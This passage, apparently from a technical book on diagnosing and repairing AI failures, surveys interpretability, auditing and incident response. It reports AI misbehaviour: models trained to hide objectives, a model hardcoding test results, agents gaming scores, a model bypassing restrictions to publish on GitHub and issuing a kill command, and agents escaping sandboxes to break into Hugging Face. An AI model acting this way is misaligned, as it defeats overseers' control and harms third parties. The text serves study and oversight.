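A successful edit does not confirm where a fact is stored, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. A stronger trace at a layer did not generally predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 per cent.

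This may be partly because the trace had little variation left to explain, since edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the trace still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries information and where engineers can best change its behaviour are different questions. For example, a sentence in the shop's system prompt can override an outdated policy page, even though the fault is in the index. Similarly, each layer in a model adds to what the earlier layers produced, so an edit at one layer can outweigh information from several others. They hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured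 that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit at one of those layers is little evidence of where the fact was before.

These results concern short facts in old models, but the same reasoning applies to newer methods. When a change removes a failure, engineers have found a way to control it, though they may not have found where it came from.

### Comparing a model before and after training

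If an earlier version of a model behaved well, engineers can look for what changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this for GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers in unrelated fields after being fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice in one narrow field. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

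Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled the malicious answers most strongly.

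One of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour in both directions.

Stronger steering also makes more answers incoherent, so Wang and colleagues chose the strength for each feature that kept incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent. That limit is acceptable in an experiment but not in the shop, where up to one customer in ten might receive nonsense. A repair could also damage things other than coherence.

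The comparison depends on which changes researchers look for. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened most after the same kind of training. Several related to being a helpful assistant, and steering linked these to good behaviour. The failure can therefore be described in at least two ways, as a harmful character growing stronger and as a helpful one growing weaker, and interventions support both descriptions.

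#### Other ways to compare

Crosscoders learn one dictionary of features for two models at once, which makes features found in only one model easier to spot. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, which makes small changes that are easy to miss. In tests on ten models with planted behaviours, such as belief in false facts, it found directions that caused the behaviours and could be used to reduce them. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched a simpler method that doesn't use them.

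*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different designs. It suggests that such a comparison could have flagged the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model excessively flattering, before its public release. With this method, engineers don't need to know in advance what to test for, but every update changes many features, and somebody would still have had to recognise the one that mattered.

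Engineers who already suspect a trait can compute its direction in the model's activations without a feature dictionary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method from Anthropic's researchers. The researchers describe the trait in ordinary words, collect activations from answers that show it and answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along it shows whether training has strengthened the trait.

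### From a bad answer to a feature

Wang et al. note that the features that changed most between two models may not be the ones that caused the failure, and there may be no healthy version to compare. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore use answers from a single model. They choose prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and ask which features made the bad answer more likely.

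Removing each of two million features in turn would take two million runs, so they estimate the effect. For a feature with direction *d*, the score is

−(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *a* is the list of activations for a token in the prompt, *ā* is its average over many prompts, and *g* measures how quickly the model's loss on the reply rises as each activation rises. A lower loss means a more probable reply, so the first factor, with its minus sign, measures how much a small increase in the feature would favour the reply. The second factor measures how much more active the feature is than usual. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt and subtract the good reply's score from the bad one's. The estimate assumes that the effect is roughly linear and can be poor where it isn't.

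The second factor matters for fault-finding because a feature that was inactive did not produce this reply, even if manipulating it can be a very effective way to produce bad ones. Using *g* alone would find features that *could* cause the reply, while the full score favours those that probably did. The full score therefore addresses part of the problem that Hase and colleagues exposed.

The researchers applied the method to two faulty models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become malicious more generally, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of replies from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring features and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the top 100 found by comparing two models, and the average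 change was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it raised misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric. But the texts that activate it most include long political arguments about policy and government, so a company that suppressed it to stop the malicious answers might also change how the model writes about an election.

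### What else steering changes

Other experiments suggest that such side effects are common. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that steering is never perfectly targeted, because adding one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. Features with many close neighbours needed a smaller push to change whether a model refused requests, because the neighbours also contributed. An engineer could easily credit the whole effect to the feature they added.

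A feature's label can also mislead about what steering with it will do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes features that researchers would label "AI self-disclaimer" from the texts that activate them most. Steering with these features switched one model to a contemplative voice and another to speaking as "we". The paper also compares feature directions with random directions that distort the activations by the same amount. On three models, steering with the features damaged performance on unrelated tasks where the random directions did not. Anyone planning to steer a live model should therefore test it on ordinary tasks as well as measuring incoherence.

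The effects of steering features also don't simply add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested 1,024 combinations of 16 steering features on Llama-3.1 8B, using 1,400 exam-style questions. Predictions based on the features' separate effects scored 0.59 for ranking the combinations correctly. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised the score to 0.78. Sculley and colleagues described the same entanglement between a model's inputs.

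### The hidden-objective exercise

These experiments all began with a known failure, but in 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an unknown one. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, instead of doing what people want. They taught it that these programs had 52 biases, all invented for the experiment, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to hide this objective when anyone asked.

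Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. It couldn't search the training text for the invented biases or examine the activations while the model answered a harmless request. Because this team lacked both the data and the weights, its failure doesn't show which mattered more, and one team is a very small sample.

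Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives some evidence on this question, because agents can repeat the exercise many times. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the test model's objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Individual agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. Anthropic had used the same exercise while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new case. It has since released an open copy of the test model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, with its training data.

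#### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A search of the training data can find text that resembles the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the text caused it. Retraining the model without the suspect examples would test this directly, but is usually far too expensive for a large model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat. Wang and colleagues ran such a test by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o on questions from the same fields, with either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced general malice, and when the two were mixed, the result depended on the proportion. This shows that the dataset as a whole caused the malice. It doesn't show which of the 6,000 examples were responsible, and the effect may not come from any small group of them.

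#### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version of the exercise, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. None of the agent's tools searched the training data.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than as chat. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

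Internal tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. In one model with a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either of two tools that only varied the prompts.

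Finding a useful location also didn't always lead to a diagnosis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating.

These results don't settle how useful internal tools are. A more capable investigator might have followed that hint, but the test models may also be unusually easy targets, because narrow finetuning can leave clearly readable traces in the differences between a model's activations before and after training (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Sheshadri and colleagues accept that behaviours which emerge more diffusely in training could be harder to find. Outside such experiments,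 Anthropic has tried sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods in the alignment assessment of a Claude model.

### Is the location worth finding?

Engineers want to locate a failure inside the model because retraining the whole model to correct one behaviour can disturb others, as the shop finds whenever a new version handles refunds differently. Turning down a single feature might be a narrower repair. Steering experiments make this doubtful for now, because features overlap and their effects interact, so a small change to the activations can still affect many behaviours.

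A stronger argument for locating a failure is that it can show that seemingly separate problems may share a cause. A company that treated malicious answers and undesirable endorsement as separate problems might train against each and never learn that one feature was involved in both. A model trained only to stop giving the bad answers that testers found may keep the tendency behind them and show it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did, so a located feature can be useful for detection even if nobody uses it to steer the model.

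In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the overactive feature is closer to an error (a wrong internal state), and the fault was the bad advice in the fine-tuning data. The original GPT-4o already contained the feature, presumably because its training text included many unpleasant characters. Anyone who suppresses the feature but leaves the data alone can expect the problem to return at the next round of training.

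Sceptics of localisation also argue that a behaviour may be spread over too many parts for a short list to explain it. Ten features could control the malicious answers, and the weakening of helpful features also contributed. This may not matter for a repair, because engineers need only one part they can adjust to fix the behaviour. It matters more for a claim that the model is now safe, since the parts they didn't find may still produce the failure under other conditions.

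Backup pathways can also hide the source of a failure. If two routes through the model can each produce the bad answer, switching off either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one part at a time will wrongly rule out both. Testing parts together would reveal them, but OpenAI's dictionary of more than two million features has far too many combinations to test. Causal tracing can show that restoring the original activity at one place is enough to bring an answer back, but not that the answer depends on that place.

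When several explanations fit equally well, as with two faults that share a signature, engineers have to find a case where the explanations predict different results, such as a new set of prompts or a model with different fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' features carried over to several misaligned models, which makes a coincidence unlikely but does not show whether the harmful features or the helpful ones are more responsible for the misalignment.

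The most practical objection to locating a failure inside the model is that a repair may not require it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. After 200 harmless examples, it no longer showed misalignment in their tests. This was much less work than searching two million features. Internal measurements might help to check whether such a repair lasts or only hides the tendency.

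The online shop can't do any of this work because, like the fourth team, it has only API access. It can still help the AI company by saving pairs of good and bad replies to the same message, along with everything the model received. Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed only 35 such pairs for their first case, and a busy support assistant could produce that many in a day.

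## What can safely be corrected before the cause is known?

A shop that is losing money on wrong refunds can't wait until someone finds the bad page in its index, let alone a faulty feature in the model. It needs a correction that will help even if its first guess about the cause is wrong. Some corrections require knowing only which function is causing the harm, while others work only if engineers understand the fault fairly well.

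### Six corrections

The table starts with the correction that needs the least diagnosis. The speeds are rough and apply only if the shop prepared for each correction in advance.

| Correction | What the shop needs to know | Speed | Main side effect | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or switch off a function | Which function does the harm | Seconds to minutes | Customers with valid claims wait | See whether wrong refunds stop |
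| Fall back to an older model | That the older model behaved better | Minutes to a day | Improvements disappear and old faults return | Rerun the failed conversations on the older model |
| Roll back a change | Which change began the trouble | Minutes to a day | Useful parts of the change go too | See whether the failure rate returns to its earlier level |
| Edit the prompt | How to describe the unwanted behaviour | Minutes to hours | The new line affects every conversation | Ask the same questions with and without the line |
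| Add a filter | How to recognise a bad message or reply | Hours to weeks | The filter blocks some harmless ones | Measure its detection and false-alarm rates on new cases |
| Retrain the model | What to reward, or which examples to remove | Days to months | Any other behaviour may change | Use tests that played no part in the training |

Restricting a function is often better than switching it off. For example, if staff approve each refund, customers with valid claims still get their money, though later.

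Some failed conversations would succeed on a second try anyway, as some of an agent's failed runs would, so the shop should also rerun them without the correction.

A repair is hardest to check when the failure is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, and after the repair the shop sees 10,000 conversations without a failure. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be about a 37 per cent chance of this result. To lower that chance to 5 per cent, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or in general about 3/*p*, where *p* is the old failure rate.

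### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic version of its model. Offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release, generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company relied on the offline tests and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

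The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that the update had added as a training reward. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, both the training and the trial would favour flattery, so the trial could miss a fault that the training had introduced.

OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

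The prompt edit reduced the harm in the meantime. OpenAI could write it without knowing the cause, since the edit only had to describe the unwanted behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which means at least 70 million on an average day, so even a partial remedy was worth having a day earlier. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of the edit's effect.

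The rollback didn't need a diagnosis either. The update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Withdrawing them all avoided slow tests of the combinations, but it also removed any real improvements and restored whatever sycophancy the earlier version had. OpenAI calls that version "more balanced", but its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

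OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this fault. The rule about testers' impressions is more useful against faults nobody has thought to test for, provided managers apply it even when the measurements look good.

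### The Cruise collision

OpenAI's rollback would have worked whichever part of the update was at fault. Some automatic responses suit only certain faults and can do harm if the system misidentifies the fault.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was driving through San Francisco when a human-driven car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

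| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detected a collision but placed it at the side of the car |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car set off again to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw it pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software registered a mismatch between the wheels' rotations and ordered a stop |
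| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. The software estimated where the impact had been from its record of nearby objects just before the collision. The car's body then hid most of the pedestrian from its lidars (laser sensors), which could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly determined that she was beside the car.

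The software detected the collision but wrongly located it at the side of the car, so it chose to pull over into the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software decided it still had to move. The software also failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, but this didn't affect its choice, because after a collision it treats anything that isn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

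Pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump, because a car standing in traffic can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state the car tries to reach. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and another action might be safer. Entering safe mode on a spacecraft requires only detecting a fault, but pulling over also depends on knowing where the impact was and where the lane ends, and the Cruise software was wrong about both.

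Stopping the dragging required less knowledge. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, but it detected that the wheels weren't turning together, which was enough to trigger a stop. Without that stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

#### Choosing a default under uncertainty

Engineers can compare two responses by weighting the harm of each by how likely each possible fault is. Suppose standing still in traffic has a harm of 1 after any collision. Pulling over has a harm of 0.1 after an ordinary side impact, but 100 if someone is under the car. If *p* is the chance that someone is there, pulling over is worse when

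0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* > 1,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.9 per cent. With these invented figures, the car should stay where it is even if it is 99 per cent sure that nobody is underneath. On a motorway, standing still would be more dangerous and the threshold would be higher.

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have waited for remote staff to approve any movement, because it had lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. Exponent likewise says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Remote staff connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short.

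#### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software. After three weeks of simulations and reviews of past driving, the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the morning after the collision. It could have stopped its cars from pulling over after any collision while it investigated why this pullover had gone wrong, but the recall report lists no such restriction. Cruise later estimated that a repeat within three weeks was unlikely, but it didn't have that estimate when it left the cars running.

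Cruise says its software update would have kept the car still on 2 October. The company first installed the update on test cars with human supervisors. But ordinary driving couldn't have confirmed the repair. By the 3/*p* rule, that would have taken 30 to 300 million miles without such a collision, and the whole fleet had driven little more than five million. The evidence had to come mainly from simulations, which cover only the situations that engineers thought to include.

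Also, the update changed only what the car does after a collision. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in the first place. Koopman notes that this car had kept accelerating while the pedestrian crossed its lane, before the other driver hit her.

### When a workaround removes the evidence

A correction that removes a symptom can also remove the pattern that would have led engineers to the cause, as Anthropic found when a workaround hid a compiler bug. It is therefore safer to save full records of the failed conversations, and the version of each part of the system, before applying a correction. The law sometimes requires this. Engineers should also keep a copy of the uncorrected system for testing, and set a date to retest without the workaround.

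A pattern of symptoms can reveal a lot, as a harmless case at OpenAI shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, which didn't look alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that the mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style that accounted for 2.5 per cent of all answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

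If OpenAI had filtered the word "goblin" out of the answers in November, a check of the answers wouldn't have revealed this concentration, and the training that produced the habit would have continued. A filter covering every creature would also have removed mentions of frogs, most of which turned out to be legitimate.

Because of this concentration, engineers suspected the training for the Nerdy style. They compared answers the model had produced for the same tasks during training, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it used some of the model's own answers as later training examples.

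In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the personality had removed most of the symptom but left the learned habit in place.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training examples, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. The company added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent, and published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can check whether the habit remains. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely without the reward, so the case is good evidence for the diagnosis but doesn't yet show that retraining ended the habit.

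### Retraining without finding the cause

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward before it changed the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether a good measurement of a failure could be enough to correct it without knowing the cause. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and claims that a source doesn't support. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy and political bias.

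Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that rises from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which is lower when results are uneven. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. If any test showed no improvement, the geometric mean was zero.

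For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods generally also worked in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

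The agents had some diagnosis to work from, because the research they read included explanations of how each failure arises, but they didn't have to find the source of the failure in the particular model. Against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), their methods also edited the direction in the model's activations that controls refusals. The agents also needed several measures of each failure, because when they trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

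#### What the repairs damaged

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues gave each retrained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. They rejected a method only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points would usually pass.

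Instruction-following got worse in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be chance, but if the results were independent, all ten would drop by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Several repairs started from the same model, so the results aren't fully independent, but counting only the five different starting models still gives a probability of 1 in 32. The repairs probably did make the models worse at following instructions. The shop would be worse off if its assistant flattered customers less but ignored the refund rule more often.

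A repair for one failure can also worsen another. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

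An agent that repairs a model to raise a score may also find ways to raise the score without repairing the model. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by an agent that resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance. None of these became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

This kind of repair also requires someone to notice the failure and build tests for it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its newer models, and suspects changes in training were responsible. Its audits before release had not indicated anything so severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by attacking a target it isn't permitted to attack.

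## When should a person be called, and who may stop the system?

Someone can switch off the shop's refund tool in seconds, but only if they see the alert and know they are allowed to act on it. An escalation procedure defines severity levels by written criteria, names the person who decides at each level, and sets a time after which an unanswered case moves up. It also specifies who may stop the system without asking for approval, and what has to be true before anyone restarts it.

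NIST's current guidance on security incidents, the 2025 revision of Special Publication 800-61, asks organisations to triage and prioritise incidents, escalate them as needed and apply criteria for starting recovery. It leaves the levels, names and time limits to each organisation. Procedures written for AI are also general so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, divides its treatment of critical safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting.

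### A ladder for the support assistant

The shop could use four levels. A case goes on a level if it meets any one of that level's criteria, and a case that fits two levels goes on the higher one.

| Level | Criteria | Who decides | Moves up if unanswered after | May do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong reply that cost nobody more than £100 | Support agent on shift | One working day | Correct the reply, compensate the customer |
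| 2 | A wrong refund above £100, or five of any size in an hour | Shift supervisor | 30 minutes | Make staff approve every refund |
| 3 | Wrong refunds above £1,000 in a day; one customer's data shown to another; a level 2 case unexplained after two hours | Engineer on call | 10 minutes | Switch off any tool or the whole assistant |
| 4 | A threat to someone's safety; many customers' data exposed; an action that the assistant's permissions should have ruled out | Head of operations, then a named deputy | 5 minutes each | Keep the assistant off, call in the AI company and lawyers |

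A rota gives the name and telephone number behind each job title. The £9,000 refund for a kettle goes straight to level 3.

The time limits cap the loss, provided that software acts when nobody answers. Suppose the assistant again pays 20 wrong refunds an hour at £40 each, and an automatic check against the order database counts them. After 15 minutes, the fifth wrong refund triggers an alert to the supervisor, who is at lunch. At 45 minutes the case moves to the engineer, who is asleep. At 55 minutes software automatically switches off the refund tool, and the shop has lost about £730. Without the automatic shutoff, the loss would keep growing until somebody responded.

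Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. Any employee who sees a level 3 or 4 case may switch off the refund tool without permission, and nobody may discipline them if the alarm turns out to be false. Only the person who decides at that level may switch it on again.

Stepping down should happen in stages. At first, the tool is restored but staff approve each refund. If one refund in 100 had been wrong, about 300 correct proposals in a row would be reasonable evidence that the repair worked, by the 3/*p* rule. The engineer also reruns the conversations that failed. The assistant pays refunds by itself again only after these checks, and the engineer records who decided this and why.

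### How many reviewers the alerts need

A person who reviews alerts is another stage in the cascade, with a limited capacity and an error rate. The cascade described earlier flags 5,855 exchanges a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes

5,855 × 5 minutes = 29,275 minutes, or about 488 hours,

which is 61 eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer works five days in seven, the company needs about 86 people, before holidays and breaks. Only 855 of the flags are real, so each harmful exchange that a reviewer confirms takes about 34 minutes of work.

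A review team working 61 shifts a day can handle 5,856 cases, one more than arrives on an average day. If 10 per cent more cases arrive one day, nearly 600 will be left over, and clearing them at one extra case a day will take more than a year and a half. The team therefore needs spare capacity, for the same reason that a plant operator needs a limit on alarms.

Few companies will hire 86 people for this. Ten reviewers given a random selection would read 960 cases and find about 140 of the 855 harmful ones. It makes more sense to let the monitor refuse or pause by itself in ordinary cases, group alerts with the same apparent cause, and send reviewers the cases where a decision can still change the outcome.

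Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of a full queue. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards during training. A person had to judge each environment the monitors flagged, and by spring 2026 faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, and put them back only after someone had fixed them.

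#### How well people judge alerts

Reviewers can trust monitors too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it among pilots and doctors, and a reviewer who assumes that a conversation is fine because no monitor flagged it makes the same mistake. Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alert because so many earlier ones were false. In the example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 85 per cent of the time.

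Anthropic found the second error among its own staff. In some cases, reviewers dismissed flags on flawed environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in training too long. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how often this happened or whether the backlog contributed. We can't infer either from the studies of pilots and doctors, because those concern different tools and work.

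An operator can measure how often its reviewers miss failures by mixing old, confirmed failures into the review queue. Fifty a day would add less than 1 per cent to the work in the example. If reviewers dismiss five of the fifty, they probably miss about a tenth of the real cases too. They would then confirm about 770 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the example.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

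The information a reviewer receives matters as much as the number of alerts. Suppose staff must approve any refund above £100, and the assistant pays one customer four refunds of £99 for the same sofa. Each payment is below the limit, so a monitor can detect that the assistant has got around it only by checking the payments together.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes unwanted actions by a model built to work alone for very long periods. The actions occurred during limited use inside the company, and tests before deployment hadn't revealed them. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only in the company's Slack chat. It instead followed a benchmark's instructions and published the results on GitHub, despite restrictions meant to prevent this.

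OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a user's restriction or a safety limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The user understands the task but also wants it finished, so leaving the decision to them would be a poor arrangement for the most severe cases.

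Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It gives no numbers and warns that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay.

Its severity ratings are also debatable. One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it ran. A written criterion should specify whether severity depends on what happened or on what could have happened. Using what could have happened is safer for deciding whom to call.

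### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows that staff had received several earlier signals. Times are in UTC.

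| Date | Signal | Who noticed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network | A security monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had failed the night before | Monitoring systems, then responders | Take the service offline, revoke credentials, rebuild; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
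| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Hugging Face | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual requests linked to internal accounts | The security monitoring tool | Responders began stopping test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders, then Hugging Face | Block the test entirely |

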